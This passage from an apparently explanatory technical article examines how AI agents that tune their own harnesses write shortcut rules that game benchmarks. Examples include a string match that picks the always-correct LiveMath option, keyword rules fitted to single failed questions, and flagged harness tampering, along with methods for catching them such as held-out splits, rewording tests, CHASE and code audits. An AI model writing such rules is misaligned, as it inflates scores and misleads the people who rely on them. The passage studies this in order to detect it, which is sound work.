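The later rules may even have done some harm. The eight questions that v2 missed included the three that the developers later fixed, which are logged as failing in every earlier version. If the fixes worked without a reranker and broke nothing else, v4 should have missed at most five questions in the whole benchmark. It missed at least seven in the held-out set alone, so it must have failed at least two questions that v2 had got right. This assumes that the improved ranks in the log are positions before reranking, which seems likely for the second and third places, because a reranker that identified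 the right conversation would have moved it to first.

The fixes may still help when a reranker is present. The reranker chooses among only the 20 conversations that the search ranks highest. A name boost that moves a conversation from 40th place to 15th wouldn't change recall at 5 by itself, but the reranker could then move that conversation into the top 5. According to the log, the tests still to be done include a run of v4 with a reranker on the 450 questions and a run of plain search with a stronger embedding model, which might make some of the rules unnecessary.

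The perfect score also depended on which model did the reranking. Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet both reached 100%, while another company's model, minimax-m2.7, reached 99.2% on the full set. That is four misses, one more than v3 had with Haiku before the three fixes.

### Names on a second benchmark

The developers also tested MemPalace on LoCoMo, a benchmark of 1,986 questions about ten long conversations, each divided into sessions. Here too they first reported a score of 100%, measured as recall at 50. But no conversation has more than 32 sessions, so a program that returns 50 results returns every session. The developers acknowledge this in the log and treat recall at 10 as the honest measure. Plain embedding search scores 60.3% on it.

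In LongMemEval, a user talks to an AI assistant, and a friend like Rachel may come up in only a few conversations, so her name helps to find the right one. In LoCoMo, two named people talk to each other, and both names occur in every session. The name rule therefore cuts the distance of every session by 40%, which leaves their order unchanged.

Names also weakened the keyword score. The question "What did Caroline research?" has the keywords "Caroline" and "research". Every session contains "Caroline", so a session without "research" still has an overlap of one half, and with the same weight of 0.3 as before, its score rises by 15%. The score of a session with both words rises by 30%, which puts it only 13% ahead if the two sessions' embeddings are equally close to the question. If the program ignores the name, the first session gets no boost and the second still gets 30%, so the second leads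 by 30% instead of 13%.

In v5, the developers removed people's names from the keyword score, and MemPal reports 88.9% recall at 10 without a reranker. The whole scoring method, not just this change, produced the gain over plain search. The developers had now written opposite rules for the two benchmarks, boosting names after a failure on LongMemEval and ignoring them in the keyword score after failures on LoCoMo. The 50 tuning questions and the 450 held-out ones could not have revealed the problem, because they all come from histories in which a user talks to an assistant.

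An earlier rule about names did worse. It searched only the parts of a conversation filed under the person named in the question, and scored 58.0%, slightly below plain search. The filter excluded some of the evidence about Caroline because it was in a session filed under John, who had spoken more. The developers then searched everything and gave a 15% boost to the parts filed under the named person. After these and other changes, the score rose to 75.6%.

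How useful a name is depends on how many stored conversations contain it. BM25, the formula Turnbull's agent started from, accounts for this by giving rare words more weight. It would give "Rachel" a lot of weight in one history and "Caroline" almost none in the other, without having to identify either as a name. Dey and Viradecha report that MemPalace added BM25 to its search in version 3.3.0.

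## What a held-out score can and cannot show

The MemPalace developers chose their 450 "held-out" questions after reading failures from all 500, so those questions had already shaped the rules. If they had split the questions before the first edit, the held-out score could have shown how much of the gain carried over to questions nobody had tuned on. Even then, it would not have exposed a rule that fits the whole benchmark.

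### How to split the questions

Developers should set aside the held-out questions before any person or agent has seen a wrong answer. They should save the list of these questions, and keep the questions and their answers out of every folder the optimising agent can read.

Questions that share evidence, a template or most of their wording should be grouped before they are assigned to sets, and each group should go into one set. A diary benchmark might contain both "When did I last water the ferns?" and "On what date did I last water my ferns?" If one is in the search set and the other is in the held-out set, a rule written for the first also raises the held-out score. Some duplicates are harder to spot, such as two questions that depend on the same note or come from the same template.

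Holding out whole question types and sources also helps. Ding and colleagues did this with CREATE, a benchmark of creative association built from relations between things. Their search set covered five common relations, including occupation and place of birth. Of the 561 held-out questions, 107 were new questions about those five relations, 263 were about other biographical, family and career relations, and 191 were about relations in science and medicine. For the diary assistant, the developer could hold out one owner's entire diary and every question that asks for a count. The developer should report scores on familiar and unfamiliar types separately. If scores improve only on the familiar types, the rules may depend on how those questions are usually worded.

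Developers should score the held-out set once, after tuning has ended. If they dislike the result and go back to editing the system, the set becomes a validation set, and they will need new questions for the next final score.

A held-out score also needs a confidence interval. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 360 correct answers out of 450, p is 0.8 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/450) = 0.037, so the interval runs from 76.3% to 83.7%.

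This formula works badly near 100%, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is better. For MemPalace's score of 442 out of 450, the Wilson interval is 96.5% to 99.1%. That range just includes the 96.6% that plain embedding search scored on all 500 questions before the developers added any rules.

A comparison of two versions of a system should run both on the same questions and count only those where the results differ. Suppose the new version fixes 12 questions and breaks 3. The net gain of nine questions is two percentage points, which is less than the 3.7-point margin of error. But if the versions were equally good, each of the 15 differences would be equally likely to favour either one, and 12 or more would favour the new version only 1.8% of the time.

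Both calculations assume the questions are independent. If the 450 questions were 150 sets of three near-copies, and the system always got all three in a set right or all three wrong, the margin would grow from 3.7 to 6.4 points.

### Two splits that tested the gains

Wang and colleagues tested harness tuning on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. They used 45 tasks for search, 10 for validation and 34 as a held-out set. On the held-out tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3% to 64.5% after tuning, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average stayed at 63.2%.

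In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues tuned and tested on the same 89 tasks. The average score rose from 67.6% on a single attempt to 79.0% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed. But the original harness solved 82.0% with five attempts, so the extra attempts could account for the whole rise. On a single attempt, the tuned harness averaged 69.7%, a gain of 2.1 points.

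Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits encoded shortcuts for particular tasks. The held-out results show no sign of a large reusable gain, but they can't establish that the edits were shortcuts. With 34 held-out tasks, each task is worth about 2.9 points, so the set was too small to show whether a gain of 2.1 points carried over. The edits might instead have neither helped nor hurt. Wang and colleagues suggest that a basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve, which would leave little for a better harness to improve.

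A split by date gave a more varied result in economics. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Shin (2026) had Claude Code look for ways to combine 23 forecasts of euro-area growth into one. The simple average is a strong method because estimates of who forecasts best are unreliable. Three separate runs tried a total of 661 programs on data up to 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs ended, and scored the final programs on it once.

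The table gives each program's forecast error as a multiple of the simple average's error, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Run | Search data, 2000–2016 | Held-out data, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three programs beat the average on the search data. On the held-out data, the first two kept part of their advantage, but the third did worse than the average.

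This would have been hard to predict from the code. The first program held up even though it looks overfitted. It weights forecasters by their recent errors raised to the 14th power, an exponent the agent chose after trying others between 2 and 20. A simpler version of the third program had a higher error on the search data (0.869) but a lower one on the held-out data (1.020), even though it left out a seemingly prudent step, mixing the main forecast with 30% of a more standard one.

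The held-out period has only 36 quarters, though, and no program's difference from the simple average was statistically significant. When Shin rebuilt the dataset with revised growth figures, the third program's held-out result changed from 1.089 to 0.962, while the other two barely changed. The third program's failure is therefore uncertain.

Shin also warns that the model may have learned data in training that is missing from the agent's folder. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the programs, could have learned about growth after 2016 this way. The same problem affects any public benchmark, because the held-out questions may be in a model's training data even if nobody uses them for tuning.

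### A rule that fits the whole benchmark

Held-out questions usually come from the same source as the search questions, so they can share that source's quirks. For example, the LiveMath option about a stronger result, described earlier, appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and it is the right answer every time.

All three tuning methods that Ding and colleagues tested found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote its rule as a string match, which in simplified form works like this:

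```python
for option in question.options:
    if "stronger result can be proven" in option.text:
        return option.label    # answers without calling the model
```

With a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the Meta-Harness system correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included this option and 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall score was 75 out of 124 (60%), with a 95% interval of about 52% to 69%.

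That interval is a reasonable estimate for new LiveMath questions, but not for a mathematician's questions that lack the special option. If those questions were otherwise similar, 31% would be a better guess, and it is far outside the interval. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which questions were held out, but not for a regularity that all the sets share.

A held-out set can expose some surface rules but not others. A question-specific rule fits only one or a few known questions, so it raises the search score and leaves the held-out score unchanged, or lowers it if the rule also fires by mistake on held-out questions. A benchmark-wide rule raises both scores because it fits a regularity that runs through the whole benchmark, including the held-out questions.

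The same rule can be question-specific or benchmark-wide, depending on the benchmark's wording. The diary assistant's check for "last" is question-specific if only the fern question uses that word for a latest event. If the benchmark's writers always used "last" for latest events, the check is benchmark-wide and will also work on the held-out questions in any random split.

A validation set has the same weakness. LiveMath's 18 validation questions also contain the special option, so the string match would tend to pass a check on them. Ding and colleagues selected a final harness from each of 16 Meta-Harness runs by search score and, separately, by validation score. Selecting by validation score improved the held-out result in 10 runs and worsened it in 6. The average gain was 8.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.8 on LiveMath. The shared option may partly explain the smaller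 gain on LiveMath, although 18 questions are also too few to distinguish similar harnesses.

Holding out whole question types can expose a rule that depends on one type's wording, but not one that relies on a pattern common to all types. Ding and colleagues' ALFWorld program, which never called a language model, completed 93.3% of the held-out games even though the search set covered only three of the six kinds of chore. They suggest that the model writing the harness may have learned about the benchmark before the search, which would have let it write rules for chores missing from the search set.

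A developer who suspects a trigger can split the stored held-out results into questions that contain it and questions that don't. LiveMath's unremarkable 60% overall splits into 100% on questions with the trigger and 31% on those without. The gap shows where to look, but it doesn't prove that a rule is responsible, because questions with the trigger might be easier. The method works only for triggers that somebody has already noticed.

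### How repeated use wears out a validation set

A validation set is meant for repeated use, but each score reveals a little about the examples in it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how this can inflate scores in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and used half of the examples for validation. A simulated analyst looked for columns of numbers correlated with the label in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both halves but only 50% on fresh data, the score expected of any classifier when labels are assigned by coin toss.

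Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the validation data. For each query, the program compares the search score with the validation score. If the difference is below a cut-off, which itself has noise added, the program returns the search score, which the analyst already knew. Otherwise, it returns the validation score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false gain.

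Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true score until the budget is spent, however the analyst chooses the queries. This requires a large enough validation set whose examples are drawn independently from the same source as the future cases. The set's required size grows slowly with the number of queries but much faster with the number of times the search score is found to be inflated.

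This makes Thresholdout poorly suited to a loop that writes question-specific rules. Each such rule widens the gap between the search and validation scores. Once the gap exceeds the cut-off, almost every further query uses up some of the budget.

The proof also requires far more data than most benchmarks have. Its constants imply about 55 million validation examples for 100 queries, a budget of ten, and answers within five percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

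*The Ladder* protects a competition leaderboard by showing a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old best. A contestant therefore learns nothing from small random differences between submissions. With k submissions and n examples, the error in the best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). This guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent draws from the source of interest.

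It is also weak for small sets. With 450 questions and 100 submissions, the theorem allows an error of more than 40 points whatever the step. The paper also gives a practical version that sets the step using the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In the example with 12 questions fixed and 3 broken, the step would be about 0.9 points, or four questions. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic. A submission no better than the current best would pass it about 15% of the time.

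These theorems cover the worst case, and ordinary reuse often does much less damage. In a competition on judging photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. Bertran and colleagues had to provoke overfitting by giving their agents the validation data. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. An agent that writes keyword rules from individual failures may be closer to these agents than to an ordinary contestant.

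*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a more recent method designed for tuning loops. REUSE shows the optimising agent only whether the gate accepted an edit. It applies the coin-toss test described above to the numbers of questions that an edit fixes and breaks. It requires stronger evidence as the run goes on, to account for every sequence of accept-or-reject answers that the agent could have received so far.

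Suppose the agent submits one edit per round, and we allow a 5% risk of accepting a false improvement over the whole run, all of it assigned to this test. In the first round, an edit that breaks nothing must fix at least seven validation questions to pass. By round 20, after three accepted edits, such an edit must fix at least 28, a gain of more than six percentage points on a set of 450 questions. The test would reject any rule that fixes only one question, but it would also reject many small, sound improvements.

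Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts forest types. A language model proposed changes to the program over 200 rounds. With the existing methods they compared, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes did not improve performance on held-out data. REUSE accepted no such changes and reached about the same final accuracy as the best of the other methods. But the smaller of its two validation sets had 2,000 examples, and the search could find large gains. REUSE would probably reject most edits to a question-answering system with 100 validation questions and only small gains left to find.

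Parallel tuning runs can make validation scores even less reliable. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant controls. Five tuning runs that share a validation set and exchange results are much like one contestant with five accounts.

If new questions keep arriving, the simplest solution is to replace the old ones. The agent in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) uses each new batch of data first as a test, with the analysis fixed in advance, and only then for further search. The diary assistant's developer could do the same with each month's questions, scoring the current system on them before showing any failures to the optimising agent.

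None of these methods guards against benchmark-wide rules. Their guarantees concern the true score, meaning the expected score on new questions from the same source. The LiveMath system's true score is probably about 60%, because new questions made in the same way would often include the special option, and it would still be the right answer. The string match could therefore pass Thresholdout, the Ladder and REUSE without violating their guarantees.

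## Testing with reworded questions and changed layout

A rewording test can expose rules that work across the whole benchmark, which can't be detected from a held-out score. The tester rewords the questions or changes the documents' layout, then measures how much of the tuned system's improvement remains.

Researchers were already testing language systems with reworded inputs by 2018, and two papers from 2020 set out a wider range of tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted behavioural testing from software engineering to language systems. It introduced a tool called CheckList, which has three types of test. As defined in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a minimum functionality test uses simple examples to check one ability, an invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should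 alter the answer in a known way. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes testing with contrast sets, which are small groups of similar inputs whose correct answers may differ. A system passes a set only if it answers every input in it correctly.

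### Writing the rewordings

One rewording per question is too few. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' answers to 1,500 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with their answers to versions reworded by a language model. Across all the rewordings, the result changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, at least once on 67.2% of questions. Testing one random rewording per question revealed 30% of these cases, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%.

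A tester who knows or suspects a trigger should search the rewordings for it and write some without it. For example, "On what day did I last give the ferns water?" differs from the original fern question in most of its words but still contains "last". If a rule reads stored text, as MemPalace's preference patterns do, the stored text needs rewording too.

Changing the layout works the same way. The tester can shuffle the answer options, write dates differently, or reorder the fields in a tool's output, unless the deployment guarantees the original layout.

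After rewording a question, the tester has to confirm that its meaning and answer are unchanged. In Thakur and colleagues' study, a second model judged whether a reader who saw only the new version would reach the same answer. Changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour" passes this check, but changing "8 days" to "72 hours" fails. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses a model's judgement and also requires the original numbers and answer to stay the same. *perturber* (2026) also measures edit distance, roughly the share of characters that changed, because a near-copy would pass any check of meaning.

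Models used to check rewordings may all miss the same errors, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare theirs with human judgement. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a model and also had three experts label samples of the changes most likely to alter the meaning. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. In a set of a few hundred questions, a person can check every rewording by answering it without having seen the original.

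If one writer rewords all the questions, that writer's style can become a new regularity. Language models tend to write complete, tidy questions, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may make reworded questions easier for other models. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, asked for short, medium and long versions of each answer option and removed duplicates that differed only in capitals, punctuation or articles. Using more than one model and including some human writers also helps. If the writers receive only a description of the information to ask for, they can't copy the original wording.

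### Questions built around the trigger

General rewordings may miss a rule's weak points, so the tester should add one set of questions that express the intended meaning without the trigger, and another set that contain the trigger but mean something else. The table shows both sets for the diary assistant's check for "last", using the notes of 3, 10 and 17 May.

| Question, asked in June | Correct answer | Program's answer |
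|---|---|---|
| "When did I last water the ferns?" | 17 May | 17 May |
| "On what date did the ferns get their latest watering?" | 17 May | 3 May |
| "When did I first water the ferns last month?" | 3 May | 17 May |

The pattern doesn't match "latest", which has the right meaning, but it does match "last month" in a question that asks for the earliest note. The program gets one of the three questions right and fails the contrast set.

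Both kinds of question are necessary. A program that always returned the newest note would answer the "latest" question correctly however it was worded, and only the "last month" question would expose it. Consistency can therefore be a poor sign of understanding. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues found in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent across rewordings.

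MemPalace's rule for quoted phrases can be tested the same way. The invented question 'I'm reading "Dune" in bed. Which lamp did you recommend?' triggers the rule, but the answer is in a conversation about lamps. Suppose that conversation has a distance of 0.50 from the question and one about the novel has a distance of 0.90. The rule cuts the second distance by 60%, to 0.36, so the program ranks the conversation about the novel above the one about lamps.

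*LastingBench* (2025) reports a similar test of models, in which a language model rewrote questions to contradict the originals while the accompanying documents stayed the same. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several documents, Claude 3 Haiku gave its original answer to 40% of the contradictory questions. Memorised answers are a more likely cause than a surface rule, but the test can reveal either.

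### Why the untuned system needs the same test

Suppose a tuned system scores 85% on the original questions and 72% on the reworded ones. The 13-point fall might mean that the system relied on the original wording, or the new questions might be harder. To tell which, the tester also runs the system as it was before tuning on both sets.

| System | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
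| Untuned | 70% | 68% |
| Tuned | 85% | 72% |
| Gain from tuning | 15 points | 4 points |

Zhu and colleagues define "gain destruction" as the gain on the original benchmark minus the gain on the changed one. Here it is (85 − 70) − (72 − 68) = 11 points. A negative value means the gain is larger on the changed benchmark.

The coin-toss test from the previous section also works here. Suppose each of 200 questions has one rewording. On the rewordings, the tuned system loses 32 answers it had right and corrects 6 it had wrong. The untuned system loses 10 and corrects 6, and no question has a changed result in both systems.

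Each of the tuned system's 32 losses and the untuned system's 6 corrections reduces the gain by one question, and each of the other 16 changes increases it by one. The net reduction is 38 − 16 = 22 questions, or 11 points. If each of the 54 changes were equally likely to go either way, 38 or more would reduce the gain only about 0.2% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval for the lost gain is about 4 to 18 points. Each question contributes 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so the margin for 200 questions is 1.96 × 0.51/√200 = 0.07, or 7 points.

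When each question has several rewordings, the tester should first average the results within each question. *Position* (2025) uses a measure of this kind for a single system, subtracting the system's average score on a question's rewordings from its score on the original. Two hundred questions with five rewordings each count as 200 questions, not 1,000, because results on rewordings of the same question tend to agree.

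Zhu and colleagues calculate their intervals with a paired bootstrap. A program draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, to build a set as large as the original. It keeps all the results for a question together and recalculates the lost gain. After 20,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. The method also works when questions have several rewordings or several runs.

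For an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero, the test needs roughly 7.84 × s²/d² questions, where d is the true lost gain and s is the standard deviation of the questions' contributions. If rewording affects the gain on 27% of questions, as in the example, the test needs about 170 questions to detect a lost gain of 11 points, about 840 for 5 points, and about 5,300 for 2 points.

### How much ordinary models lose

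Models without a tuned harness also lose some accuracy when the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues measured this on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Rewording lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. Six open-weight models lost between 0 and 1.2 points. These figures use whichever of three kinds of rewording lowered accuracy most on each benchmark, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. Typos and changed spacing lowered accuracy more, by between 6.5 and 9.4 points.

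Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on six benchmarks, with five rewordings per question. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the models did worse on the rewordings, five did about the same and one did better. Across the benchmarks, models changed their answers to 15–30% of questions when the wording changed. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) also reports lower accuracy on reworded science questions, for two models with about 7 billion parameters. All these models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

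Thakur and colleagues report much larger drops, but they measure the worst case rather than the average. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. With about 20 rewordings per problem, it answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version correctly for 99.2%. A single wrong answer among a problem's versions lowers the worst-case score.

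Zhu and colleagues report more recent figures for layout changes, using untuned harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 68.0% to 64.5% on OfficeQA when the format of search results changed. GPT-5.4 fell from 76.9% to 74.7% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, when each search result gained an extra label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 56.2% to 57.1% on software tasks with a new layout. These tests used only 76, 45 and 21 tasks, so chance could explain much of the difference.

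The untuned system's two-point loss in the example is ordinary by these standards. A 13-point loss from careful rewording would be unusual, even for the least robust model in Romanou and colleagues' comparison.

### CHASE: searching for changes that remove the gain

A developer can't write targeted questions for a trigger that nobody has noticed. In CHASE, the method Zhu and colleagues propose in *Bad Genius*, one agent tunes the system by editing its harness while a second, called the Challenger, searches for such weaknesses. The Challenger looks for a change of presentation that keeps every task the same but removes as much of the gain from tuning as possible. It can rename files, reorder search results or change the format of a tool's output, but it can't edit the harness.

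In each round, the optimising agent edits the harness using results from the search set. The Challenger then writes eight changes as executable specifications. A program discards any that are invalid or repeat an earlier change, tests two of the rest on separate tasks, and picks the one that removes more of the gain.

Picking the larger result favours results that are large by chance, so the program measures the lost gain again on new tasks. One change on FinanceBench appeared to remove 6.67 points of gain in the first measurement but removed none on the new tasks. The program adds a change to a permanent archive only if the second measurement reaches a threshold, which was 7.5 points on OfficeQA and 5 on some other benchmarks.

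From then on, the program rejects any harness that loses more than 5 points of gain under an archived change. Among the remaining harnesses, it keeps the one with the highest score on the original benchmark. The untuned harness always qualifies because it has no gain over itself. When tuning ends, the researchers score the final harness once on held-out tasks.

The Challenger's assurance that a change is fair doesn't count. Code checks seven conditions, and every one must hold:

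- The question and its correct answer are the same.
- The documents have the same contents, with nothing added, removed or moved between them.
- The same documents and tools are available, with the same limits on their use.
- The scoring program gives the same verdicts on a fixed set of right and wrong answers.
- Nothing has changed except the features that the Challenger declared.
- The change does not depend on the question, its answer, its source or the set it belongs to.
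- Repeating the change gives the same result, and any reversible change can be undone exactly.

On OfficeQA, the optimising agent began by telling the model to keep track of units. It also made the program remove stop-words from searches, limit them to eight terms, and accept passages that matched any term instead of all of them. These edits gained 8.16 points on the search set. The Challenger suspected that the harness relied on finding units and notes in their usual places around a table. Its code moved the text of each search result into a new field labelled as table context. The tuned harness then scored 5.10 points below the untuned one. On 24 new questions, the change reduced the gain from tuning by 14 points, so the Challenger's change entered the archive.

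This didn't confirm the Challenger's suspicion, because the code never moved the units. When Zhu and colleagues also moved the units and notes, the score stayed the same. The gain was lost, so the improvement depended on the format of the search results, but we can't tell from this which of the edits was responsible.

In the second round, three new versions gained between 9 and 15 points but lost too much of that gain under the archived change. The program therefore returned to the untuned harness. The third round produced a version that gained only 4.08 points but met the limit. It still removed stop-words, but it required every other search term to match and accepted partial matches only if that search found too little.

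The final harness scored 68.9% on 76 held-out questions, compared with 68.0% for the untuned one. With the changed format, the final harness scored 68.0% and the untuned one 64.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### What the CHASE results show

The strongest evidence for CHASE comes from Syn-Ledger, a benchmark of 320 synthetic arithmetic tasks that Zhu and colleagues built with known shortcuts. Each task has twelve documents, two of which contain the necessary amounts. Five cues help identify these two: a short file name, a shallow folder, a high rank in the search results, amounts near the start of the document, and a particular table format. Each cue is present in seven-eighths of the necessary documents. In a second version, the cues don't help identify the necessary documents.

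The table shows scores on 208 held-out tasks. HarnessEvolve, a rival tuning method, screens edits for quality and performance and selects a harness using separate validation tasks.

| Harness | With shortcuts | Shortcuts removed | Gain with shortcuts | Gain without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 81.89% | 15.22% | | |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 11.70 | 3.04 |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | 5.29 | 23.08 |

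HarnessEvolve has the best score on the version with shortcuts but loses most of its gain without them. CHASE's score falls by 49 points, but the untuned harness's score falls by 67. Part of the fall may come from harder tasks, because the necessary amounts are more often in the second half of a document when the shortcuts are removed. A program can open only half a document at a time, and only six times per task.

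The Challenger was never given the version without shortcuts, so CHASE's result there doesn't come simply from tuning to the test. Another method, which selected edits by their scores on that version, reached only 32.69%.

The result on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, is weaker evidence. The archived change put tags around each problem description and reversed the order of the fields in the tools' output. HarnessEvolve's gain over the untuned harness fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, while CHASE kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. But with only 21 held-out tasks, HarnessEvolve's loss is equivalent to one task, and the difference between the two methods' scores could be due to chance. CHASE, unlike HarnessEvolve, had also tuned against this change.

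Zhu and colleagues reversed the columns of tables in OfficeQA, a change CHASE had not encountered. The CHASE harness and the untuned harness both scored 67.1%, so CHASE's 0.9-point gain on the original layout disappeared.

They also prove an upper limit on how much of the gain would be lost if every shortcut were removed, assuming that the archived changes can together remove them all. With 76 questions and two versions of the benchmark, this limit is at least 73 points above the measured loss at 97.5% confidence, so it is useless at that scale. The search also uses many tokens. On OfficeQA, CHASE used 2.4 times as many tokens for tuning as HarnessCompass.

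### Rewordings that change the difficulty

A rewording can keep a question's meaning and still make it much harder. In Thakur and colleagues' study, models lost 11.7% of their correct answers when spaces were added and 48.9% when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions. Janeiro and colleagues tested models that choose the answer option whose wording they rate as most probable. Replacing only the correct option with the rewording a small model rated highest raised that model's accuracy on school science questions by about 8 points. Rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12.

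Testing the untuned system corrects for much of this, but a system that starts with more right answers can also lose more of them. Thakur and colleagues found that when the wording changed, strong models lost far more right answers than they gained, while weak models often gained more than they lost.

In the 200-question example, the untuned system lost 7.1% of its right answers and corrected 10% of its wrong ones. If the tuned system had done the same, its score would have fallen from 85% to 80.4%, and its gain over the untuned system would have shrunk from 15 points to 12.4, even with no surface rules. This effect could therefore explain 2.6 of the 11 points lost from the gain.

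A better comparison also includes rewordings that keep the trigger. "On what day did I last give the ferns water?" keeps "last", while the question about the "latest watering" doesn't. If the gain remains on rewordings with "last" but not on those without it, the most likely cause is a rule about that word. If the gain shrinks equally on both, either the new questions are harder or the system depends on something else in the original wording.

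### Rules that survive rewording

A long enough keyword list can pass a rewording test. The diary assistant's longer list from earlier ("last", "latest", "most recent") would handle most of the rewordings a language model is likely to write, although "last month" would still trigger the rule by mistake.

Rules that a language model applies by meaning are harder to expose. The LiveMath system prompt described earlier, for example, favoured the option about a stronger result. Rewording that option would make little difference, because the model could still recognise it and the option would still be correct every time.

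To test this rule, someone has to write questions in which the option is present but wrong, for example because no stronger result can be proved. A model that checks the mathematics should reject the option, while one that has only learned to prefer it will choose it. This is a directional expectation test, since the correct answer changes. CHASE would never produce it, because its validity checks require every answer to stay the same.

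If the optimising agent sees which rewordings failed, it can add their words to the keyword list. Those rewordings are then part of the search set and no longer a reliable test for keyword rules. The tester should keep some rewordings back for the final measurement, preferably ones written by someone who wrote none of the others.

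## Reading the code for surface rules

Reading the code can reveal rules that a rewording test misses, such as a long keyword list or a prompt rule that a model applies by meaning. *Meta-Harness* counts this visibility as an advantage of tuning code instead of a model's weights, because a reader can see brittle chains of if-statements and hard-coded answers. Zhu and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that benchmark-wide shortcuts can escape both human readers and automatic checks, since a fixed filter covers only the patterns that somebody anticipated.

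Anyone who reads the harness can see the phrase "stronger result can be proven" in the LiveMath rule, but they have to search the benchmark to find that the option containing it is always correct. An audit therefore needs both the code and the benchmark's text, as well as a sample of real inputs.

### An audit of one function

Suppose a later version of the diary assistant asks a language model to pick the right note, unless this function answers first:

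```python
RECENCY_CUES = {"last", "latest", "repotted", "dentist"}

def resolve_time_frame(question, notes):
    """Find the note that fits the question's time frame."""
    words = set(re.findall(r"[a-z]+", question.lower()))
    if words & RECENCY_CUES and len(notes) <= 12:
        return notes[-1].date            # the newest note
    return ask_model(question, notes)
```

The function splits the question into words. If any word is on the list and there are at most 12 notes, it returns the date of the newest note. Otherwise it calls the model.

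The audit begins by comparing the tuned code with the starting version, using a tool such as git. In this case the whole function is new. Checking each edit only against the version before it is not enough, because a bad edit missed early can last for the rest of the run. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model look for tampering in the published edit histories of systems that rewrite their own harnesses. In two of the systems, edits it flagged in the first ten iterations were still active after 80 to 100 iterations.

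The edit history also shows when each line was added, and the logs, if the developer kept them, show which failures the agent had just read. If "dentist" was added right after a failed question about a dentist, it was probably written for that question.

Next, the auditor lists every string, pattern and number in the new code. A short script can do this with a parser, such as Python's `ast` module. The excerpt has four cue words, the pattern `[a-z]+`, the number 12 and the index −1. The pattern only splits text into words, so it doesn't determine any outcome by itself. The 12 is more suspicious, because nothing about diaries explains why a thirteenth note should change the method. Perhaps the system got a search question with 13 notes wrong without it. The list should also cover data files and settings, because an agent can easily move a word list there.

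### Searching the benchmark for the same text

The auditor then counts how many questions contain each string, and runs each regex over the questions to see what it matches. The search should match parts of words, because Turnbull's agent had put "medicin" and "vacat" on its stop-word list, and a whole-word search would have missed both. If the rules are applied to stored documents or answer options, the search should cover those too.

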